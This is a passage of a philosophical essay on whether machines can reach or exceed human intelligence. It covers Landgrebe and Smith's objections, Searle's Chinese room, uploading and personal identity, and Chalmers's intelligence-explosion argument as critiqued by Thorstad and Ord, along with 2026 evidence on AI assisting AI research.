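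Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) reports that some people wonder whether the proof is the beginning of superintelligence. There are two reasons for caution. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, Alpöge says that he steered the work, beginning with a simpler case, and that Claude contributed a key idea near the end. The proof is therefore evidence of what a mathematician and a machine can do together, although the 722 papers OpenAI released in October make it hard to give people most of the credit in general. Mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because a computer can check every attempt and a model can fail millions of times without hurting anyone. A diplomat gets far fewer attempts and may never learn whether a different approach would have worked.

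### Systems too complex to model

*There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, makes the best-known recent argument that machines will never equal human intelligence. It argues that there can be no mathematical models of how people behave in dialogue, so no program can reproduce that behaviour, and that general intelligence requires it. Programs now converse fluently about almost any subject. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that this still falls short of real dialogue, in which the speakers' intentions keep shifting, but they would then need to specify what a program would have to do to prove them wrong.

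Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), now in its second edition, makes a broader argument, which they restate in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026):

1. A computer runs algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Nobody can model such a system adequately.
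4. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

In a review of the first edition, Simon (2023) calls the claim that AI cannot adequately model complex systems the linchpin of the argument. Landgrebe and Smith support this claim with the concept of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average for one case over a long time equals the average over all possible cases. They borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to show how these averages can differ. In each round, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large group of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who starts with £100, wins once and loses once has £90. The typical factor per round is √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 0.95, so almost everyone eventually loses nearly everything, while a few winners keep the average rising.

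Anyone who studied only the crowd's average would wrongly advise people to play. Landgrebe and Smith think AI developers make a similar mistake on a much larger scale. A system trained on examples is reliable only if new cases come from the same distribution, and they argue that human life never meets this condition.

The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that Landgrebe and Smith's argument shows at most what is impossible with present mathematics. To show more, they would have to prove that no other kind of model could exist. Rapaport also doubts that AI needs a perfect model. Human drivers have accidents, so a self-driving car doesn't need a mathematical guarantee of safety to drive as well as they do. He notes that experts whom Landgrebe and Smith cite on complex systems describe those systems as algorithmic.

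People, like machines, learn from the past and face a changing world. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the brain can respond suitably to new situations without preparation, and that intelligence is this ability. But as materialists, they believe that a physical system does this. Evolution produced that system without a mathematical model, and training may likewise produce abilities that engineers could not have described beforehand.

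They are more convincing against an exact simulation of the brain, which would require knowing the initial quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ particles. Nobody could measure that state, but Chalmers's argument needs only an approximate copy.

Landgrebe and Smith also distrust the evidence that AI is improving. One standard test of programming ability used real problems from public software projects. OpenAI examined 138 of the test's problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Leading models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. These models at first scored about 23 per cent on a newer test that drew on private code, compared with more than 70 per cent on the old one, although the new tasks were also harder. Landgrebe and Smith admit that bad tests don't show that an ability is missing.

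The same suspicion can't explain the Riemann proof, because nobody had a proof that could have leaked into the training data. Their paper appeared in October, a month after the Navier–Stokes announcement, but does not discuss AI's mathematical results. They could say that mathematics is what they call a logic system, meaning one that explicit equations or rules can capture, and that machines will still fail in offices, in courts and on battlefields. This is probably their best defence, but it gives them little reason to rule out an intelligence explosion, since designing AI is largely mathematics and programming. They grant that language models are very effective at programming when people carefully review the results.

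In the new edition they add an argument that recalls Dreyfus. Practical intelligence, they say, works below the level of consciousness and could never supply training data. A robot can collect its own data by trying things and seeing what happens, as children do, but this is much slower than checking proofs. Machines may therefore surpass people in some kinds of work long before others.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

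If a machine proves theorems better than anyone but can't run a kitchen, it is unclear whether it is more intelligent than a cook. Müller objects that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to treat intelligence as a single scale for ranking every agent, and that neither discusses intelligence at any length.

Suppose one system scores 9 for mathematics and 3 for negotiation, and another scores 5 and 6. If both abilities count equally, the first has the higher total, 12 to 11. If negotiation counts double, the second does, 17 to 15. Neither weighting is obviously correct, so there may be no fact about which system is more intelligent. This is a particular problem for Kurzweil, who measures his 2045 threshold in computing power. Müller thinks equating intelligence with processing power in this way has obvious weaknesses.

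Chalmers replies that his argument for an explosion can replace intelligence with two abilities, G and H. G must help to create systems with more G, and people must be able to build a machine that has more of it than they do. H is an ability we care about that grows along with G. For example, G might be programming and H some kind of scientific reasoning. If better programmers can create still better ones, and scientific reasoning improves with programming, both abilities will grow.

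Daniel Dennett worried that any measure people devise would be too centred on humans. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about.

This reply is enough to save the idea of an intelligence explosion, but it narrows the forecast. Chalmers concedes that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. He finds it more plausible that science would improve with G than that happiness would, and he expects intelligence to correlate more with calculation than with wisdom. A forecaster who expects superhuman programmers therefore needs separate evidence that they would also govern well or answer moral questions correctly, which Forethought's proposal for handing over decisions assumes.

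### The Chinese room

The discussion so far has not depended on whether a machine has an inner life. John Searle's 1980 thought experiment is an argument against what he called strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a closed room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols by shape. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes out answers so good that they think a Chinese speaker is inside. He still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer does only what he does in the room, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

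A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole room understands Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head and still not understand a word. His opponents think two minds would then share one head, which he found absurd. The dispute continues, partly because each side relies on a strong intuition about a case nobody has encountered.

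Whoever is right, Searle's argument does not affect the claim about intellectual work, because he stipulates that the room's answers are excellent. If someone passed in a request for a better computer chip, the room would return a design that worked. For this reason, Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour in his argument for an intelligence explosion. He says that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

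Landgrebe and Smith argue differently against conscious machines in *Why machines do not understand* (2023), claiming that computers cannot be given will or consciousness because neither can be modelled mathematically. This argument has the same problems as their general one. They also assume that a computer could be conscious only if its program modelled consciousness, but brains became conscious without such a model.

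Chalmers argues that a computer could be conscious if it had the right organisation. Nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but nobody knows how neurons do it either. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every signal exactly as the originals did. The person behaves as before and insists that nothing has changed. There are three possibilities:

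- Consciousness vanishes suddenly, so that at some point replacing a single tiny part removes all of it.
- It fades gradually, so that a person with half her experience gone sincerely describes the sunset as vivid as ever.
- It stays.

Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that a person's consciousness would fade or suddenly vanish as silicon parts replaced their neurons, so he concludes that consciousness depends on organisation rather than material. A critic can answer that the person's reports don't prove they are still conscious, because the silicon parts would produce the same words either way. Chalmers accepts that fading is logically possible, but anyone who believes it would happen has to accept that people could be badly wrong about their present experience without being confused or ill.

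Even if the argument works, it applies only to a machine with the same organisation as a brain. Today's language models are organised quite differently, so the argument gives no reason to think that they are conscious or that they aren't. Kurzweil goes further than the argument allows. According to Chalmers, Kurzweil thinks that intelligent machines which *appear* conscious will almost certainly be conscious, though he admits that believing in anyone else's consciousness takes "a leap of faith".

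### A copy made while the original lives

Kurzweil's patternism holds that a person is a pattern and could survive in a different material. He compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which persists even though the water is always new. Much of the matter in our bodies also changes over the years, and we survive, so he infers that the person is the pattern. Hayles would object that this already treats the body as unimportant. The pattern in the stream also persists through a continuous flow of water, so the comparison doesn't show that building the same pattern in another stream would move the first one there.

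Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The two have the same organisation and the same kinds of experience, but they are two people. If Chalmers were killed, he would not survive as the twin. He concludes that organisation alone doesn't determine who someone is, though he thinks it does determine whether someone is conscious.

He then supposes that a machine scans Dave's brain and starts a conscious copy, DigiDave, without harming the original, whom he calls BioDave. BioDave will naturally think that he is Dave and that the house and savings are still his. If DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. This suggests that a scan that destroys the brain kills the patient and creates someone else.

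There are three main ways to resist:

| Reply | What it says about Dave | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Closest continuer | He survives as whoever is most closely related to him, so as DigiDave only if BioDave is gone | His survival depends on what happens to someone else |
| Both are Dave | The same person is in two places | BioDave can stub his toe without DigiDave feeling anything |
| Fission | He survives as both, though strictly he is identical to neither | Both may have a claim to his house |

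Chalmers considers fission the optimist's best reply. This reply follows the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that what matters in survival is a relation a person can have to two later people at once. A patternist can accept this, but has to give up the idea that uploading simply moves a person from one place to another.

### One neuron at a time

The gradual replacement of neurons is the better case for patternism. Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with silicon each month for 100 months, without interrupting his consciousness. Losing 1 per cent surely doesn't turn him into someone else. If he is the same person after every step, he is the same person at the end, when no neurons are left. Someone who denies this seems to have to say that one particular step kills him, and with smaller steps that could be the loss of a single neuron, which happens to people all the time.

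The argument has the same form as the puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet eventually no heap is left. Dave might likewise survive to a slightly smaller degree each month. Chalmers replies that, if so, the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might be slowly killing us too.

If Dave survives over 100 months, he could presumably survive the same process in hours, then minutes, then seconds. At the limit the surgeons replace everything at once, which is the destructive scan again. The argument from gradual replacement therefore implies that Dave survives the scan, which contradicts the argument from the living copy, so they can't both be sound. A pessimist can reply that the intermediate stages matter. A ship whose owner replaces one plank a year remains the same ship, but a duplicate built from new planks is another ship.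 Barry Dainton similarly holds that gradual uploading preserves the person, because it keeps a stream of consciousness going, and that destructive uploading doesn't.

Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubt that a person could survive either process. They argue that objects don't jump from place to place, but an uploaded person would have to, going from a body in Australia one moment to a computer in America the next. Chalmers replies that a decree can instantly move a university to another town. He adds that gradual uploading involves no jump, since part of the original system is present until the last step. The second reply is more convincing because universities, unlike people, exist partly by decree.

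Philosophers are divided on whether a person would survive a teleporter that destroys the body and builds a duplicate from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38 per cent leaned towards survival, 31 per cent leaned towards death, and the rest took neither side.

Chalmers is more guarded than Kurzweil, who promises that our mortality will be in our own hands. He is inclined to be optimistic about destructive uploading but would hesitate to undergo it. He is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, and would choose it over staying in an increasingly slow biological body. In 2012 he also expressed some sympathy for the view that there are no deep facts about survival. On this view, memories, bodies and streams of consciousness connect us to our later selves in various ways, and none of these connections is the one that really counts. Uploading would then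 be about as good as waking up tomorrow, but only because ordinary survival amounts to less than we thought.

Kurzweil's merger is closer to gradual replacement than to a scan, which is in its favour. But it is supposed to multiply people's intelligence enormously, which is a problem for patternism in particular. If Dave is his pattern, a change that leaves almost none of that pattern should end his existence, however gradual it is. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign of the mind if each stage continued the psychology of the one before. Kurzweil can say the same, but then Dave remains the same person because a continuous history connects the stages, even if his pattern changes completely.

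## The argument for an intelligence explosion: a forecast without a philosophy of history

Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, because such a machine is by definition better than people at every intellectual task, including the design of machines. He didn't appeal to a law of history or to any direction in evolution to support this forecast.

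Suppose the best machine people can build is ultraintelligent in Good's sense. By definition, it is better than people at designing machines, so it can design one better than itself. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but an explosion also requires that each later machine be able to improve on itself, that the improvements not become too small, and that somebody let the machines make them.

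### From AI to AI++

In 2010 Chalmers restated the argument so that anyone who rejected it would have to say which premise was wrong. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

| Premise | Time allowed | Chalmers's main reason |
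|---|---|---|
| There will be AI | Centuries | People will be able to emulate a brain |
| If there is AI, there will be AI+ | Decades | Engineers can improve the methods that produced AI |
| If there is AI+, there will be AI++ | Decades | More intelligent machines are better at designing intelligent machines |

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning if nothing prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities. Together, the premises imply that there will be AI++ within centuries, under the same condition.

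Chalmers chose long periods to make the premises easier to accept. He thought hardware trends were a poor guide to the date, because the main obstacle was software and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but gave it a better than even chance by 2100. The 2040 estimate looks rather cautious after the AI-written mathematics of 2026.

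Besides his argument from emulation, Chalmers argues from evolution that there will be AI. Evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom objected that people would find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved even if that happened on only one planet in a billion. Our own existence is therefore weak evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. Chalmers partly accepted this objection in 2012 and relied mainly on the argument from emulation.

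The step from AI to AI+ depends on whether the method used to reach human-level intelligence can be improved to go beyond it. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers notes that doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. Similarly, a more accurate emulation of a mathematician's brain would only be more like the mathematician. Machine learning is different because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so this premise is more plausible now than when Chalmers wrote.

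### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers imagines a series of machines leading from AI+ to AI++. The first AI+ designs a machine more intelligent than itself by at least a certain margin, the new machine does the same, and eventually one of them is intelligent enough to count as AI++. The series depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises at least in proportion.

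Suppose AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, if such a number makes sense. If every machine can design one that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the forty-ninth generation passes that level. If the gains instead keep halving, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the machines will improve for ever but never get more than about 21 per cent above where they started. If the gains shrink more slowly, as 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ per cent and so on, there is no ceiling, but a hundredfold increase would take some 60 billion billion generations.

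The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking increases will reach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series because they require each machine to exceed the last by at least a fixed amount. That is correct, but he admits that one can then doubt whether a series meeting this requirement exists.

He gives two reasons for believing the thesis. First, Alan Turing was only a somewhat better designer than the average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed "nothing of importance". Second, it would be surprising if evolution, which didn't select for maximum intelligence, had come close to the highest level possible. The second reason supports the claim that higher levels exist, but not that a series of steps leads to them.

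A teacher in Chalmers's audience at Berkeley suggested a parody of Good's argument. If a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher, and training teachers is a kind of teaching, then a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a teaching explosion. But teachers have trained teachers for thousands of years without one, perhaps because a pupil's brain can take in only so much. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone can't establish the conclusion. A defender has to show that designing machines differs from teaching people. It may well differ, since engineers can add memory to a program but not to a pupil.

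Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries in 2012, and none of them focused on the proportionality thesis. He called this a mild disappointment, because he thought the prospects for a full singularity might depend largely on that thesis.

### What counts as a defeater

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument at the City University of New York and thought it was dreadful. In an account of the talk on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ and gave no reasons for his premises, as if others had to disprove them. He also thought the clause about defeaters reduced the argument to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)".

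The published paper answers most of this by giving the definitions and reasons and by limiting what can count as a defeater. A nuclear war or a decision to stop would count, but a ceiling on intelligence just above human level would not, because machines would then be unable to design anything much better, and the argument would be wrong. So the defeater clause doesn't make the conclusion trivial. The distinction is not always clear, though, and Chalmers accepts that resource limits might be classed either way. If the energy for the next generation of machines runs out, one could call that a defeater or say that the ability was never there.

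Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because human intelligence is rising anyway. Average IQ scores had been going up by about three points a decade. Chalmers replied that this would add only 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people at the level of AI+ but not people as far beyond present humans as humans are beyond mice.

Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters concern motives: people might not want to build such machines, or might prevent others from building them. When he raised this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government wouldn't prevent their development, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build them first. The 2026 calls to slow down suggest the question is more open than the cadets and staff thought.

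### Thorstad's doubts

Ten years after Chalmers expressed his disappointment, the philosopher David Thorstad examined the proportionality thesis in a working paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). In the abstract, he called the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis "scientifically implausible", which he softened to "undersupported" in a later version. He grants that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach human level, but he doubts the growth that is supposed to follow.

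Thorstad finds two faults in the example of Turing. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so his example is little evidence about the fiftieth generation of self-improving machines. Relying on it also confuses intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and his early machines couldn't design anything.

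Thorstad also gives five general reasons for doubt, one of which is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Advocates usually have in mind machines hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent growth a year, and twenty years even if intelligence doubles every two years. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite at eighteen months. A claim of such rapid growth needs strong evidence, but a weaker claim needs less. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that if AI merely made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate, along with many of the same dangers.

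Thorstad objects that large increases in computing power have produced only modest increases in ability. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly.

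Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure that shows exponential improvement, and Ord's answer for chess and Go is a player's odds of winning. The Elo ratings used in both games are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying those odds by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year therefore improves linearly in Elo, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow by about 78 per cent a year. This doesn't refute Thorstad, because Ord thinks it unclear whether progress in chess is better described as linear or exponential, and better odds at chess don't make anyone better at designing computers.

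Bottlenecks are another of Thorstad's reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as they like but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. For example, if developing a new model takes ten months and machines could do nine months of that work almost instantly, development would still take about a month, however clever the machines became. Progress would stop accelerating at that point, though a new model every month would still be very fast.

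Physical limits may end the progress too. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, packing them more tightly makes chips overheat, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that physics sets limits but sees no reason to think the human brain is near them. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence doesn't require much power. Ord adds that growth could stop at many levels below the ultimate limit, such as the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, or when suitable training data runs out.

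The remaining claim is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it led to less than one. In chip making, the research effort needed to double the number of transistors rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Bostrom modelled the growth of intelligence as the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improvement, and he gets an explosion by assuming that the difficulty falls as intelligence rises. His evidence is that computers kept doubling in capacity under roughly constant effort. Thorstad uses the chip-making figure to show that the effort wasn't constant.

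Replacing human researchers with machines could greatly increase the number of researchers, but it doesn't make new ideas easier to find. Whether the increase is enough depends on how quickly the number of researchers grows compared with how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

### When harder ideas don't prevent acceleration

Ord begins with the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is some measure of AI ability, k is a constant, and r says how strongly present ability helps to produce more. It is Sandberg's equation for knowledge with different letters. The table shows what happens if A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year.

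| r | Kind of growth | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 9.9 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Slower than linear | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 0 | Linear | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| ½ | Quadratic | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 1 | Exponential | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 2 | Singular | 2.0 | 10 | 100 | Infinite in year 10 |

For values between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. Any value above 1, even 1.001, gives singular growth, though the critical date may be far off.

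In one economic model, r depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find (β) and how much extra researchers add (λ). The value of λ is 1 if twice as many researchers do twice the work, and less if they get in each other's way. With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β, so progress is slower than exponential whenever ideas get harder to find. If AI does the research and A measures how efficiently it uses its chips, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, and r becomes 1 + λ − β.

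If β were 0.5 and λ were 0.8, to use invented figures, human researchers would have an r of 0.5 and AI researchers an r of 1.3. Ideas would get harder to find at the same rate in both cases, but growth would tail off with human researchers and be singular with AI researchers. Thorstad's evidence about drugs and chips is therefore not enough to settle the matter. If β were 1, the AI researchers would have an r of only 0.8, and he would be right. Ord also notes that this is a model of an explosion in labour, because the machines become more numerous without becoming more intelligent.

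Some defenders think sheer numbers would be enough. Chalmers argues that even if nothing could be much cleverer than a human, a being that could do the work of the Manhattan Project in a second would be about as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog. Google DeepMind developed a similar idea in a June 2026 report, *From AGI to ASI*, which 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026) describes for Chinese readers. A thousand copies of a human-level AI, growing tenfold a year, would become a hundred million in five years. If they thought a hundred times faster than people and shared what they learned, the group would be a superintelligence even though no single copy was.

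This argument does not depend on the proportionality thesis, but it does require a great deal of computing power. A low λ would seriously weaken it, and λ could be low if a hundred million copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas.

### Why singular growth needs ever shorter cycles

The differential equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI developers work in steps. They build a model, use it to help build the next one, and wait until that one is ready. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time, and it matters more for singular growth than the size of each improvement.

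Suppose that each cycle takes a year and adds the square of the present ability. If growth were continuous under the same rule, ability would become infinite in a finite time. With yearly cycles, starting from 1, it rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in five years. Ability remains finite at every date, because only finitely many cycles fit before then and each adds a finite amount.

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had described in 1985 how shorter cycles could change this. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI takes over the work of designing them. After the first doubling, the designers themselves run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The total is

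2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and at the end of the fourth year the speed would be infinite. Yudkowsky made the same argument in 1996. Chalmers calls it a speed explosion and points out that it could happen without any machine becoming more intelligent.

Shrinking is not enough, however, because the cycles have to shrink fast enough. If they take a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the machines complete about 12,000 of them in the first ten years. The total time has no limit, so the cycles never pile up at a particular date. Ord's theorem states the requirement exactly. Growth is singular if and only if

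- the lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite time, and
- the improvements add up to an infinite amount.

Exceeding one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Even improvements that grow faster than any exponential won't produce a singularity if the cycle lengths shrink like 1, ½, ⅓, though small, diminishing improvements can produce one if the cycles shrink slightly faster.

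In Solomonoff's example, the designers would finish ten doublings about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year, leaving about 17 hours to design, manufacture and install the next generation of chips. Nobody has suggested how a factory could do that. If new chips always took at least three months, the first four doublings would still arrive on schedule, after three years and nine months, but speed would then double only once a quarter. It would grow sixteenfold every year, but only exponentially.

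Ord thinks an intelligence explosion, if there is one, would most likely follow roughly this course. Progress would start at human speed, accelerate while AI shortened the cycles between generations, grow exponentially at a fast rate once the cycles couldn't get any shorter, and finally plateau. A legal waiting period between generations, like the one AI companies discussed in 2026, would impose a minimum cycle length sooner.

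Kurzweil, the person most closely associated with the singularity, also doubts that growth will be singular in the mathematical sense. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, which Ord cites, he preferred the equation dA/dt = kA log A, which gives growth faster than any exponential but finite at every date. He wrote that "it is hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world.

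### How the measure changes the curve

Chalmers noticed in 2010 that his argument depends on how one measures intelligence. If it works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. He therefore restricted it to scales that fit our ordinary sense of what counts as much more intelligent. That is reasonable, but our ordinary sense is vague when a machine's abilities are uneven, for example when it can win mathematics prizes but can't find a bug in a spreadsheet.

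Ord finds that the choice of scale often affects whether growth is linear, exponential or faster, as with the chess ratings. It usually doesn't affect whether growth is singular, because if a quantity passes every finite level by some date, so does its logarithm.

A measure of performance can go to infinity when a program has merely stopped making mistakes. A program that gets 90 per cent of its tasks right makes one mistake in every 10 tasks on average. At 99 per cent it makes one in 100, and at 99.9 per cent one in 1,000. If it reaches 100 per cent, the average run between mistakes becomes infinite, which appears as a singularity on a chart of that measure. Ord warns that a popular measure of AI progress has the same weakness. It is the research group METR's estimate of the longest task an AI can complete, with length measured by how long the task takes a human. The estimate could in theory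 go to infinity on routine computer work without the AI being as intelligent as a person in other ways.

Ord also shows that part of the curve can't establish whether growth will be singular. Monthly growth of 10 per cent, then 20, then 30 looks like the start of an explosion to infinity, but if the pattern continues, ability stays finite at every date. This agrees with Thorstad's complaint that one example from Turing's time can't establish what happens over many generations. It also counts against Thorstad, since a period of poor returns can't rule out a later explosion. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, which are easier to measure than intelligence.

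### AI research in 2026

The argument was hard to test while machines did no AI research. They now do a good deal of it, but the evidence is mixed.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and investment.

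On 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports. AI systems now help to design, train and debug their successors. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) notes that he did not claim the loop runs on its own and said that people would continue to oversee it.

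The two statements may be compatible. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November, and AI could have helped to release them faster without making the best model improve faster. AI's help may also have become important only in the autumn. Amodei had said in September that AI was speeding up progress, so the effect may also differ between laboratories.

Thorstad's bottlenecks would produce a steady rate of progress. If writing code takes a fifth of the time needed for a new model, an AI that did it instantly would make progress only 25 per cent faster. But progress would also be steady if ideas were getting harder to find and AI was making up the difference. The October report therefore counts against the view that the process described by the proportionality thesis has already produced an explosion. It is much weaker evidence about what will happen when AI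 can also do the work that takes up the other four-fifths of the time.

Part of that remainder is deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model planned experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. The study compared each model with the best attempt by human experts (24 took part), measuring how much computing power each needed to reach the same score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, at about a thirtieth of their average cost per run. With so few tasks, the efficiency figure is uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37.

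The trend shows why Ord worries about measures. Measured by efficiency, the best models' ability to choose experiments doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since, a rate that would multiply it sixteenfold in a year. Measured by final performance on the same tasks, it doubles every 14.6 months, or grows by less than 80 per cent a year, with no sign of acceleration. A forecaster could therefore argue for or against an explosion from the same experiments by choosing one measure and ignoring the other.

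AI does less well at deciding what is worth studying. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with those preferences 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers and 50 per cent for guessing. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, a political science paper, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

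These results bear most directly on the step from AI to AI+. A machine now chooses experiments better than the experts it was compared with, as has also happened in parts of mathematics, and this ability helps to build better AI. The results don't test the step from AI+ to AI++. Testing that step would take several generations of machines, each doing most of the work of designing the next, and nobody has done this yet, so the proportionality thesis is still mostly a conjecture.

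### What the argument does without

Chalmers's argument needs much less philosophy than the others. He uses evolution as an example of how intelligence arose, but his argument doesn't depend on evolution having a direction. His conclusion is conditional in the way Popper allowed, since it concerns what intelligent systems will do if they have the ability and nothing stops them. Because he measures intelligence by behaviour, he can leave aside whether the machines are conscious or whether anyone could survive an upload. The only claim he needs from the philosophy of mind is that machines can do the intellectual work.

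Chalmers does extrapolate from a trend when he discusses pace. He expects AI+ soon after AI partly because of "the way that computer technology always advances", with every product soon obsolete. Popper would have asked what conditions keep the trend going. The extrapolation is modest, since the trend has to last for only a few decades, and a forecaster could replace it with measurements of how long each generation of AI takes to build.

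The argument also gives no reason to think that an intelligence explosion would be good. Chalmers says it could end disease and poverty or destroy all sentient life, and he declines to say which is more likely. But his forecast still involves questions of value, because he thinks the most likely defeater is that people won't want the machines or will stop one another from building them. Forecasting an explosion without the words "absent defeaters" therefore requires predicting those decisions, which will depend partly on whether people think the result would be good.
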